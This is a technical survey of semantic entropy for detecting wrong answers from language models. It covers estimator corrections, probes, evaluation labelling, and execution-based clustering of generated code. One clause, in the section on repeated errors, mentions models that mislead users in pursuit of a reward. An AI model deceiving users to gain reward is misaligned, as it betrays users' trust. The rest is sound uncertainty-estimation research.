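If the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected missing mass for ten samples is 0.056. The third meaning accounts for more than half of this. The plug-in estimate averages 0.69, compared with a true entropy of 0.80.

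The simplest correction, named after George Miller and William Madow, adds $(k-1)/2n$ to the estimate, where $k$ is the number of clusters among the $n$ samples. For ten samples split seven, two and one, it adds 2/20 and raises the score from 0.80 to 0.90. If all the samples agree, it adds nothing, even though a model that gives a different answer 10% of the time will still produce ten matching samples in 35% of cases.

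McCabe and colleagues measured the error on five real models by comparing the discrete score from ten samples with a likelihood-weighted score from 100. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers each, the typical (root-mean-square) error was between 1.3 and 1.4 nats. On HotpotQA, whose questions have one correct answer, it was between 0.3 and 0.8 nats. The 100-sample score is itself a plug-in estimate, so the true errors may be slightly larger. These figures don't account for clustering errors, and wrongly split clusters could hide the bias or even outweigh it.

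### Estimating the meanings that the samples missed

Ecologists face a similar problem when estimating species diversity from a small catch, and several of their methods apply here. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of clusters with exactly one sample, divided by the total number of samples. Many meanings that appear only once suggest that many others have not been sampled yet. For ten samples split into clusters of seven, two and one, the estimate is 1/10.

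The Chao–Shen estimator first uses this to shrink the observed shares and leave room for the missing mass, so 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09. It then divides each meaning's entropy term by the probability that the meaning appears in the sample. A meaning with a probability of 0.09 has a 61% chance of appearing at least once in ten samples, so its term of 0.217 becomes 0.355. The total is 1.00, compared with 0.80 for the plug-in estimate and 0.90 with the Miller–Madow correction.

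Good–Turing fails at both extremes. If no cluster has exactly one sample, the estimated missing mass is zero, and if every sample has its own cluster, the estimated missing mass is one and the entropy formula is undefined. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine Good–Turing with a softer count of meanings, computed from a graph whose links are weighted by the NLI model's entailment probabilities. They adjust the entropy using the larger of the two estimates of the number of meanings, or the graph's estimate alone if every sample has its own cluster. On BioASQ, this lowered the typical error to between 0.8 and 0.9 nats. But the adjusted entropy can also be too high. For three questions put to Google's Gemma-3-12B, a very rare second meaning appeared in the first ten samples, and even with 100 samples the adjusted entropy was about ten times the likelihood-weighted score.

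In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) estimate the missing mass by starting with a guess, $m$. They multiply the observed shares by $1-m$ and spread $m$ evenly over an estimated number of unseen meanings. They then calculate how much mass ten samples from this distribution would miss on average, and look for the $m$ that equals the result. For a split of seven, two and one, the answer is about 0.095 with one unseen meaning and 0.13 with two, so it depends on the estimated number of unseen meanings, which is itself uncertain. The method still had the lowest average error of the estimators they compared when ten samples came from simulated distributions with more than ten meanings. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) also combines Good–Turing with a graph of the answers, and reports gains mainly at the smallest sample sizes.

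A more accurate entropy estimate does not necessarily detect more errors. McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven uncertainty scores by AUROC across five models. The Chao–Shen estimator was more accurate than the plug-in estimator, but both ranked between seventh and eleventh, as did likelihood-weighted semantic entropy. The graph-based count of meanings was among the top three, and the combined count was among the top four. Entropy over strings ranked third or fourth, which conflicts with earlier results in favour of semantic entropy. The corrections are thus most useful when the value of the entropy matters, for example when comparing scores from different sample sizes. For ranking answers by risk alone, estimating the number of meanings may work better.

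### Using the probability of unseen answers

With token probabilities, one can measure how much of the distribution the samples cover instead of estimating it from clusters that contain one sample. The likelihood-weighted estimator discards this information when it divides by the samples' total probability. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues show this by halving every probability in the Walton example. The sampled answers then account for 0.4 of the probability instead of 0.8, but their relative probabilities stay the same, so the semantic entropy is still 1.07.

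Their alternative, evidential semantic entropy, uses a theory of evidence that can assign probability to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. In the Walton example there are five possibilities: George VI, Elizabeth II, another Queen Elizabeth, Edward VIII, and anything else. The answer "queen elizabeth" supports both Elizabeths, so its 0.1 goes to the pair. The 0.2 that belongs to unseen answers goes to the set of all five, because an unseen answer could be a new wording of a meaning already in the sample. To compute an entropy, the method finally divides each set's probability equally among its members:

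| Possibility | Samples cover 0.8 | Samples cover 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| George VI | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Elizabeth II | 0.19 | 0.195 |
| Another Queen Elizabeth | 0.09 | 0.145 |
| Edward VIII | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Anything else | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Entropy | 1.27 | 1.52 |

(The paper gives these entropies in bits, as 1.83 and 2.20.) The score now rises when the samples cover less of the distribution.

The evidential score can also be above zero when all the samples agree. Asked which author created Sergeant Cuff, the 40-billion-parameter Falcon model answered Charles Dickens instead of Wilkie Collins. All its samples had the same meaning, so its semantic entropy was 0, but 20% of the probability was on unseen answers and the evidential score was 0.33 nats. A correct answer, "albedo", also had a semantic entropy of 0 but a lower evidential score of 0.20 nats. The method can therefore rank some answers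 that have the same semantic entropy, though it cannot flag an error to which the model gives nearly all its probability.

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested the score on ten models and four datasets, with five samples per question. It beat each of the seven alternatives in significantly more than half of the 40 model-dataset combinations, but the margins were modest. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.832 for Llama-2-7b and 0.804 for the Falcon model, both about 0.02 above semantic entropy. All ten models date from 2023. The method is also limited to short answers. Any one long response has a tiny probability, so the samples would seem to cover almost none of the total probability even if they all meant the same thing. Length normalisation cannot fix this, because the method depends on probabilities that sum to one.

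### Steering the samples towards other meanings

Another way to deal with missing meanings is to search for them. Aichberger and colleagues start from one answer and look for single tokens whose replacement would change its meaning. They compare the answer with itself using an NLI model and compute the gradient, the direction of change that would push the NLI model's output from entailment towards contradiction. The gradient gives one score for how much each token matters to the meaning and another for how much each replacement would alter it. A third score, the language model's own probability for the replacement, keeps the new answer plausible. The method averages the three scores and makes the highest-ranked replacement, and the language model generates the rest of the answer from there. The method then returns to the original answer and makes the next replacement on the list.

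Answers obtained in this way are not random samples, so their shares would greatly exaggerate the model's uncertainty. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each answer by the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the search. Aichberger and colleagues derive a simple weight, the model's probability for the token that the search forced. Suppose the original answer is "She was born in Warsaw" and the search replaces the city with Paris, which had a probability of 0.1, and then with Kraków, which had 0.05. Counting the three answers equally gives an entropy of 1.10. If the original has a weight of 1 and the others have weights of 0.1 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.47. The derivation assumes that the search would have chosen the same position for the replacement whatever came after it in the original answer, which Aichberger and colleagues call a strong assumption.

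On CoQA, ten steered answers produced 74% more clusters than ten ordinary samples, but finding more meanings did not always help to detect errors. With the 30-billion-parameter OPT model and the corrected estimator for both methods, steering raised AUROC from 0.864 to 0.927 on TruthfulQA and from 0.831 to 0.840 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.767 to 0.768 on CoQA. The search reduces computation by at least 15% on TruthfulQA and 33% on CoQA, because each new answer keeps the original text up to the replaced token. However, it requires token probabilities and control over individual tokens, which many commercial models do not offer.

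### Allowing partial similarity

All the estimators so far, except the evidential one, treat two clusters as completely different even if their meanings overlap. They treat "1998" as equally different from "1 October 1998" and "2005". Kernel Language Entropy, which Alexander Nikitin and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the clusters with a table of similarities between every pair of samples.

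Discrete semantic entropy is a special case of von Neumann entropy, a quantity from physics that is computed from the eigenvalues of a matrix. Suppose the matrix for ten samples has 1/10 for each pair in the same cluster, including each sample paired with itself, and 0 for every other pair. Its eigenvalues summarise how the rows group together. For clusters of seven, two and one, the non-zero eigenvalues are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and putting them into the entropy formula gives 0.80. The same calculation works when some pairs are only partly similar and their entries fall between 0 and 1/10.

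In the version that McCabe and colleagues describe, the NLI model labels each pair in both directions. Entailment counts as 1, neutral as 0.5 and contradiction as 0, and the sum of the two is the strength of the link between the samples. The method then lets similarity spread along the links, much as heat spreads through a metal grid, for a time $t$ that is normally set to 0.3. For only two samples, the scores are as follows:

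| Relation between the two answers | Discrete semantic entropy | Kernel Language Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Each entails the other | 0 | 0.54 |
| One entails the other, neutral in reverse | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Neutral both ways | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Contradiction both ways | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The kernel score rises in steps as the answers become less similar, but two equivalent answers get 0.54 instead of 0, so its values are not comparable with semantic entropy. They also depend on $t$, which has no natural value. The evidence for better error detection is mixed. McCabe and colleagues ranked Kernel Language Entropy among the top three of eleven scores. But with five samples per question, Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues found it within 0.02 of likelihood-weighted semantic entropy on all four datasets, for both Llama-2-7b and the 40-billion-parameter Falcon model.

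## What the question-answering experiments found and what the measure misses

Researchers have mostly tested semantic entropy by checking how well it predicts wrong answers to factual questions. Kuhn and colleagues ran the first of these tests on four OPT models, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, using about 8,000 questions each from CoQA and TriviaQA. The CoQA prompts contained the passage and the earlier questions about it, and the TriviaQA prompts contained ten solved examples. An answer counted as correct if its Rouge-L score against the reference answer was above 0.3. Rouge-L measures textual overlap by finding the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. By this standard, the largest model answered 50.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 82.3% of the CoQA questions correctly. Its other results were as follows:

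| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUROC of length-normalised entropy over strings | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUROC of the number of clusters | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Average clusters when the answer was right | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Average clusters when the answer was wrong | 3.89 | 1.77 |

The model's samples fell into more clusters when its answer was wrong, as expected if errors come from uncertainty. On CoQA, the number of clusters did poorly at separating right answers from wrong ones, probably because so many questions had only one or two clusters that right and wrong answers often had the same number.

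Semantic entropy did only slightly better than entropy over strings (by 0.026 on TriviaQA and 0.014 on CoQA), though its lead grew with the number of samples. Two other baselines did much worse. P(True), which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022, shows the model several of its own answers, asks whether one is true, and uses the probability of the reply "True" as the score. The other baseline was the difference in probability between the two most likely answers. With the 13-billion-parameter model, its AUROC on CoQA was only 0.54, partly because the difference was often the same for two wordings of one answer as for two different answers.

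These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and the 2023 estimator is flawed. The study showed that grouping answers by meaning helps predict errors, but its AUROCs are a poor guide to those we would see with a current chat model.

### Sentence-length answers and biographies

In the 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues tested six models trained to follow instructions: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. The questions came from five datasets: TriviaQA, BioASQ, SQuAD (general knowledge from Wikipedia), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (elementary maths problems). Each model answered 400 test questions per dataset in full sentences. The models weren't given the passages that accompany some of the questions, because with them they made too few mistakes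 to study. The researchers used GPT-4 to check whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

The average AUROCs over the 30 combinations of model and dataset were:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Length-normalised entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

Embedding regression is a classifier that uses the numbers in the model's final layer to predict whether an answer is right. Unlike semantic entropy, it needs training questions with known answers, and it did worse when those came from a different dataset than the test questions. P(True) also used some solved examples in its prompt. It improved with model size, so it may be more competitive on models larger than those in the study.

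Semantic entropy beat entropy over strings by 0.10, a lead several times larger than in 2023. Full sentences probably explain much of this, since they give a model more ways to phrase the same answer, and the *Nature* paper also used a better estimator. The lead held across different kinds of model, with semantic entropy averaging between 0.78 and 0.81 for all the model families and sizes. The discrete version did about as well.

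Farquhar and colleagues also measured how accurate a model becomes if it declines the questions with the highest entropy. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, and gets 15 of the 20 questions with the highest entropy wrong. If it declines those 20, it gets 55 of the remaining 80 right, and its accuracy rises from 60% to 69%. Declining 20 questions at random would leave it at about 60%. The team averaged this accuracy over all possible cut-offs, and semantic entropy again did best. Unlike AUROC, this average depends heavily on the model's initial accuracy, so it is less useful for comparing models.

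The test on GPT-4's biographies compared discrete semantic entropy with two simpler methods. One asks GPT-4 once whether a claim is likely to be true. The other is a version of P(True) that shows GPT-4 the regenerated answers, asks ten times whether the original one is true, and calculates the share of "yes" replies. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both. It also gave the highest accuracy until the system had rejected a fifth of the claims, after which P(True) was slightly ahead. But only 45 of the 150 claims were false, so an AUROC around 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.05. Claims about the same person are also unlikely to be independent, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

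### Predicting the entropy without sampling

Drawing five to ten extra samples makes an answer five to ten times as expensive. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid this by predicting semantic entropy from a single hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer of the model computes for one token. In Llama-2-7B, this list has 4,096 numbers. They train the predictor, called a probe, as follows:

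1. Generate the model's answer to each training question by always taking the likeliest next token, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
2. Draw ten samples for the same question at temperature 1 and compute their discrete semantic entropy.
3. Divide the questions into a low-entropy and a high-entropy group, with the cut-off that keeps the values in each group as close as possible to the group's average.
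4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the group from the hidden state.

The logistic regression multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds the results to a constant $b$, and turns the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{high entropy} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Learning the weights $w$ and the constant requires 1,000 to 2,000 questions but not their correct answers, because the entropy comes from the model's own samples. Once the probe is trained, using it takes almost no extra computation.

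Kossen and colleagues tested probes on five models, including Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-70B, with questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ-Open. The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95. They did only slightly worse with the hidden state at the last token of the question, so a system could use them to decide whether to answer before generating any text.

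The highest AUROCs may exaggerate how much a probe detects. BioASQ has many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they have few possible answers. Kossen and colleagues suspect that, for a weak model, a probe can get a high AUROC on BioASQ just by recognising these questions.

They therefore ran another experiment, giving Llama-2-7B the same TriviaQA questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. With the passage, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which had mostly been around 0.9, fell too, even though no training prompt had included a passage. This is good evidence that the probe responds to the model's uncertainty and not only to the type of question.

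The natural alternative for detecting wrong answers is an accuracy probe, which has the same form but is trained on answers marked right or wrong. The two did about equally well on the kind of questions they were trained on. On other datasets, the entropy probe's AUROC was higher by 2 to 11 points out of 100, depending on the model and the length of the answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, whereas an accuracy probe may learn features of its training questions, such as which subjects the model tends to answer correctly.

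Probes require less computation but were somewhat less accurate than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. They also require access to hidden states, which is unavailable for many commercial models. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, the probe's training label for that question is "low entropy", so the probe learns to miss the same errors as semantic entropy.

### Errors that every sample repeats

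We can calculate how much repeated errors limit the AUROC. Let $r$ be the share of wrong answers with zero entropy and $z$ the share of correct answers with zero entropy. A wrong answer with zero entropy ties with the correct answers that also have zero entropy, and ranks below all the others. On average it therefore contributes $z/2$ to the AUROC. If every other wrong answer ranks above every correct one, the AUROC reaches its maximum:

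$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = 1 - r + \frac{rz}{2}$$

For example, if 20% of wrong answers and 60% of correct answers have zero entropy, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.86, even if the method ranks the remaining answers perfectly.

In the 2023 cluster counts, the questions that OPT got wrong on CoQA had 1.77 clusters on average. At least 23% of them must have had only one cluster, because the average would otherwise have been higher. This means $r$ is at least 0.23, so by the formula, discrete semantic entropy can have an AUROC of at most 0.885 for OPT on CoQA, even if every correct answer has zero entropy.

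Repeated errors are especially common when a model has learned a popular misconception. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, which is close to a worst case because its questions are designed to elicit confident mistakes of this kind. With five samples at a temperature of 0.7, the average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for correct ones. The two groups overlapped heavily, and the AUROC was only 0.58. Probes that predict correctness from hidden states scored between 0.77 and 0.92.

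Farquhar and colleagues accept the objection and limit their claim to confabulations, excluding repeated errors and cases in which a model misleads the user in pursuit of a reward. They count all wrong answers, including these, when calculating AUROC, so they regard the score as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

They also argue that confabulations are a principal category of error, because semantic entropy beat embedding regression, which could in principle detect other kinds of error as well. But embedding regression may have done poorly because it had too little training data, whatever the mix of errors. Its classifier learned from only 400 questions, and for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model it had 8,192 numbers to weigh for each one. The AUROC of 0.79 shows that many errors come with disagreement, but not what share of errors are confabulations.

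Token probabilities are a second signal that could in principle catch some repeated errors. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* notes that a model may give a low probability to the tokens of an answer even when it repeats that answer in every sample. This signal does not help when the model gives nearly all its probability to the wrong answer. Catching those errors requires information from outside the model, such as a web search. Kossen and colleagues describe such checks as complementary to uncertainty scores because they can correct an answer as well as flag it, but the checks add cost and delay.

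### Questions with several correct answers

Semantic entropy can be high even when every answer is correct, as with the request to name a city in France. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) converts semantic entropy into a confidence score that is 1 when the entropy is zero and falls towards 0 as the entropy rises. A model that varies between several correct answers therefore gets a low confidence score for all of them.

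The number of possible answers also affects how different questions rank. If a model guesses on a yes-or-no question and its ten samples split evenly, the entropy is 0.69. If its ten samples on an open question split seven, two and one, the entropy is 0.80. The guess ranks as the safer answer, even though only half the samples agree on the yes-or-no question and 70% agree on the open one. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* divides entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, but this leaves the order unchanged because both questions have ten samples.

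In theory, one could separate the two causes of disagreement by comparing several models. Aichberger and colleagues start from a standard formula for the total uncertainty of a prediction and apply it to meanings:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{CE}(p, \tilde p)\right] = H(p) + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde p)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the model's distribution over meanings, and $\tilde p$ is the distribution of another model that could also have produced the training data. The averages are over all such models, with more weight on the more plausible ones. $H(p)$ is the semantic entropy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero if two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The total, CE, is the cross-entropy.

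Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so its semantic entropy is 0.80. If the other models all have the same distribution, the divergence is zero, and the spread probably comes from the question itself. If they instead have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the same answers, the divergence is 1.17. The models disagree about which answer is most likely, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Semantic entropy is 0.80 in both cases, so it does not distinguish between them.

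However, almost nobody has a range of equally plausible models to compare, and Aichberger and colleagues call the second term particularly hard to estimate for models with billions of parameters. An easier remedy is to write questions that have only one answer. For the BSkyB question, asking for the year of the launch would have removed the disagreement between "1998" and "1 October 1998". This is easy to do for a test set but not for questions that users write themselves.

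### How researchers decide which answers are correct

An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels that say which answers are right. The usual version of Rouge-L combines two shares: how much of the answer, and how much of the reference, belongs to the common series of words. If an answer has $n$ words, the reference has $m$, and the common series has $k$, the score is $2k/(n+m)$. With a threshold of 0.3, this produces errors in both directions:

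| Answer | Reference | Rouge-L | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | Warsaw | 0.33 | Correct |
| She was born in Warsaw, Poland | Warsaw | 0.29 | Wrong |
| She was born in Paris | She was born in Warsaw | 0.80 | Correct |

When the reference is a single word, any answer longer than five words counts as wrong, even if it contains that word. Chat models often write answers that long.

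This was less of a problem in 2023, because OPT's answers were short. Kuhn and colleagues checked 200 answers from each dataset by hand and found the labels right for 96% on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA. They also tried other criteria for a correct answer. Requiring an exact match on TriviaQA lowered the model's measured accuracy from 50.6% to 39.4% but left the AUROC of semantic entropy at 0.83. On CoQA, where correct answers vary more, an exact match lowered the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.67 and nearly eliminated semantic entropy's advantage over entropy computed on strings. However, all the criteria they compared rely on matching words, so the comparison could not reveal a shared bias.

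*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) repeats the check on a newer model. Three annotators marked 200 of Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers to NQ-Open questions, deliberately including cases where Rouge-L and a language model judge, GPT-4o-mini, disagreed. The annotators found that only 40% of the answers Rouge-L labelled wrong were wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. Both methods caught 96% of the answers the annotators marked wrong. Because of how the sample was chosen, these percentages don't apply to ordinary answers, but they do show that the judge is preferable when the two methods conflict.

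Errors in the labels do not necessarily favour one uncertainty score over another. Suppose a share $a$ of the answers labelled wrong are actually right, a share $b$ of those labelled right are actually wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty score. Then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (1 - a - b)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

If both shares are 10%, a true AUROC of 0.79 becomes 0.73. Every score moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the order stays the same.

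The ranking of uncertainty scores can change when a score and the errors in the labels depend on the same thing. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that answer length has this effect. A score based on the probability of the whole response rates long answers as uncertain, and Rouge-L tends to mark them as wrong, so the score appears to predict mistakes when the only errors are in the labels. They compared eight uncertainty scores on four models and four datasets, using seven ways of labelling answers, and found that the ranking changed with the labels. Answer length alone was competitive under most of the labels based on words or embeddings, but came last under language model judges, which agreed best with human annotators.

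*The Illusion of Progress* shows that the method used to label answers as correct can change AUROC substantially. For Mistral on NQ-Open, switching from Rouge-L labels to GPT-4o-mini's judgments lowered the AUROC of perplexity, a score based on the average log-probability per token of a single answer, from 0.85 to 0.58. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.84 to 0.73. Averaged over three datasets, the switch lowered semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.71 for Mistral but raised it slightly, from 0.75 to 0.76, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

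This objection does not apply to the main results in the *Nature* paper, because GPT-4 labelled the sentence-length answers. But Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same language model to label answers and to compute the uncertainty score could inflate the AUROC, since the model's mistakes would appear in both. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for clustering and GPT-4 for the labels. Both models come from the same company and may share some mistakes about which answers mean the same thing. The comparison with human labels in the *Nature* paper's supplement makes a large effect unlikely.

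### Whether the lead over simple baselines survives

*The Illusion of Progress* also provides an independent comparison on instruction-tuned models. It used between 3,600 and 4,200 questions from each of NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, with ten samples at temperature 1. The models were tested with no examples in the prompt and with five. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three datasets, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The length baselines have results only for prompts with examples.

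| Score | Llama, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.725 | 0.784 | 0.570 | 0.635 |
| Length-normalised entropy over strings | 0.617 | 0.759 | 0.633 | 0.659 |
| Length of one answer | – | 0.671 | – | 0.693 |
| Average length of the samples | – | 0.721 | – | 0.713 |
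| Spread of the samples' lengths | – | 0.751 | – | 0.610 |

Semantic entropy comes first in three of the four columns and is 0.011 behind perplexity in the other. It beats entropy over strings by 0.014 to 0.143. The margin is smallest for Llama with examples in the prompt, probably because the examples make its answers more uniform in style, which leaves less variation in wording for clustering to remove.

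The paper concludes that simple measures of length can rival or even exceed semantic entropy. The averages support only the first claim. The best length measure for each model comes within about 0.02 of semantic entropy, but a different measure is best for each model. The spread of lengths works well for Llama and badly for Mistral, so someone choosing a measure in advance could easily have picked the wrong one. Average length beats semantic entropy on only one of the six combinations of model and dataset, and ties on another.

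Length may also have predicted errors partly because answers the judge labeled as refusals counted as errors, and refusals are usually longer than short factual answers. The two better length measures require the same ten samples as semantic entropy, so they avoid only the clustering step, which takes little compute. The spread of lengths is itself a crude measure of disagreement, since answers that differ in length often differ in content.

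Perplexity is a stronger alternative for some models because it needs only one answer. It did as well as semantic entropy for Llama with examples, using about a tenth of the computation, but did much worse for Mistral, scoring 0.635 compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy is more consistent, which matters when there are no labelled answers for testing both measures on a new model.

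Other results are less favourable. When McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven scores, semantic entropy came seventh or lower, behind entropy over strings. Studies may disagree partly because they use the name "semantic entropy" for different versions of the method. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false answers, weights clusters by likelihood and uses a different entailment model from some earlier versions, while *The Confidence Manifold* draws only five samples. The advantage of semantic entropy over simple baselines has held up with better labels and newer models in some comparisons, but it is often smaller than the 0.10 in the *Nature* paper and sometimes disappears.

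Neither model in *The Illusion of Progress* is a reasoning model, one trained to write out long working before it answers. Working through a question may remove some of the arbitrary variation between samples, so that every sample repeats a larger share of the errors that remain. The formula for the maximum AUROC shows that semantic entropy would then do worse, even if the model made fewer mistakes overall. The AUROCs for Llama and Mistral are therefore weak evidence about how well the method works on reasoning models.

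## Clustering programs by running them

The entailment test works for short answers because each answer, read together with its question, makes a claim that another answer can support or contradict. Programs don't make claims, and an NLI model given two programs usually labels them as entailing each other, regardless of what the programs do. Bouchard and colleagues collected eleven programs per problem from each of five OpenAI and Google models, and clustered them with the DeBERTa model that Kuhn and colleagues had used for trivia answers. On more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems, all eleven programs ended up in one cluster.

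The resulting scores were close to useless. Semantic entropy and the number of clusters had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.53 on Python, 0.48 to 0.56 on Java and 0.47 to 0.58 on SQL. The one exception was an AUROC of 0.74 for Gemini-2.5-Pro on Python, which is based on only about 95 wrong programs. Ties explain most of the low AUROCs. If 80% of the wrong programs and 80% of the correct ones have zero entropy, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.52, even if the score ranks all the other programs perfectly.

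The NLI model's probabilities contain some information that its labels don't. Without forming clusters, Bouchard and colleagues averaged the probability that a sample does not contradict the original program, which gave an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.71 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL. They suggest that NLI models work better on SQL because its queries look more like English sentences.

Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi (2025), in *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation*, had similar trouble with a larger DeBERTa model. They found its clusters of Python programs inconsistent, and suspect that it groups programs by shared variable names and similar syntax. In their experiment, a decoding method that explores several first tokens raised both the average semantic entropy, from 0.55 to 0.71, and the share of problems solved within two attempts, from 34% to 51%. The experiment compares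 two decoding methods rather than easy and hard problems, but it is another reason to distrust entropies from an NLI judge on code.

Other ways of comparing text share this weakness. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* compared clusters based on an NLI model, code embeddings, CodeBLEU (a measure of overlap in wording, syntax and data flow) and the programs' outputs. Clustering by outputs gave the strongest correlation between entropy and correctness on all four models. CodeBLEU detected some differences between algorithms but missed small edits that change the result.

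### Execution signatures

Running the programs avoids the problem of interpreting their text. The procedure is as follows:

1. Sample several programs from the model for the same prompt.
2. Obtain a fixed list of inputs.
3. Run every program on every input, with a time limit. Do this in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a faulty program cannot damage files or reach the network.
4. Record each program's results in order, including any errors. This list is the program's execution signature.
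5. Put programs with identical signatures in the same cluster, and compute the entropy from each cluster's share of the programs.

For a program $\pi$ and inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the signature is

$$\sigma(\pi) = (o_1(\pi), \dots, o_N(\pi))$$

where $o_k(\pi)$ is the result of running $\pi$ on $x_k$. Two lists are either identical or not, so the relation is transitive and the order of the programs makes no difference. It also takes no pairwise comparisons, because software can look up each signature in a table of those it has already seen. The inputs need no expected outputs, which makes them much easier to obtain than unit tests.

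*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) uses ten programs and ten inputs per problem. Running the programs took about 2.7 seconds per problem on a desktop processor, about as long as sampling them from GPT-4o-mini. An earlier method took about 20 seconds with 1,000 inputs.

In 2022, researchers were already grouping programs by output to choose which ones to submit. DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, ran its candidate programs on inputs generated by a second model, grouped those that produced the same outputs, and submitted programs from the largest groups. CodeT, from researchers at Microsoft, had a language model write both test inputs and expected outputs. It grouped programs that passed the same tests, and favoured large groups that passed many tests.

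Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, needed only a single input without an expected output. They defined a loss between two programs,

$$\ell(p_i, p_j) = \max_{t \in T} \mathbb{1}[p_i(t) \neq p_j(t)]$$

which is 0 if the programs give the same output on every input in $T$ and 1 otherwise. Their method, MBR-Exec, selects the program with the lowest total loss against all the samples. If a program belongs to a cluster of $k$ out of $n$ samples, its total loss is $n - k$, so the method always selects from the largest cluster. Among equals, it takes the program to which the model gave the highest probability.

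MBR-Exec, using 25 samples from Codex, produced the right result for 63.6% of the questions in Spider, a set of English questions to translate into SQL. Codex got 50.8% right when it always took the most likely next token. The gain supports the premise of semantic entropy, since choosing the largest cluster would help only if correct programs agreed with one another more often than wrong ones did.

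### Ten programs for one task

Suppose the task is "return the second largest value" in a list `xs`. Six of ten samples are `sorted(xs)[-2]` (program A), three are `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` (program B) and one is `sorted(xs)[1]` (program C). We run all three on four inputs, one after another:

| Input | A (six samples) | B (three samples) | C (one sample) | Entropy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
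| [4, 7, 9, 2] | 7 | 7 | 4 | 0.33 |
| [5, 5, 1] | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.90 |
| [3, 3] | 3 | IndexError | 3 | 0.90 |

Reading down a program's column gives its signature. On [1, 2, 3], the middle value is both the second largest and the second smallest, so all the programs agree and the entropy is 0. The list [4, 7, 9, 2] separates C, which returns the second-smallest value, from the rest, giving clusters of nine and one.

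The last two inputs contain ties. `set` removes duplicates, so B finds the second-largest distinct value, which is 1 in the list [5, 5, 1]. The list [3, 3] has no such value, so B raises an error. Either input separates A from B, giving clusters of six, three and one, but neither would separate A from C. The list [1, 2, 3, 9, 9] would have separated all three by itself, because the programs return 9, 3 and 2. A few well-chosen inputs can therefore separate more programs than many similar ones.

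C is wrong under any reading of the task, but A and B are both defensible because the prompt doesn't specify whether the second-largest value in [5, 5, 1] is 5 or 1. Of the 0.90 nats, 0.33 comes from the split between C and the other two programs, and 0.57 from the split between A and B. The larger part of the score therefore comes from the ambiguous prompt, and the best response is to ask the user how to treat ties. Sampling from a better model might not reduce that part at all.

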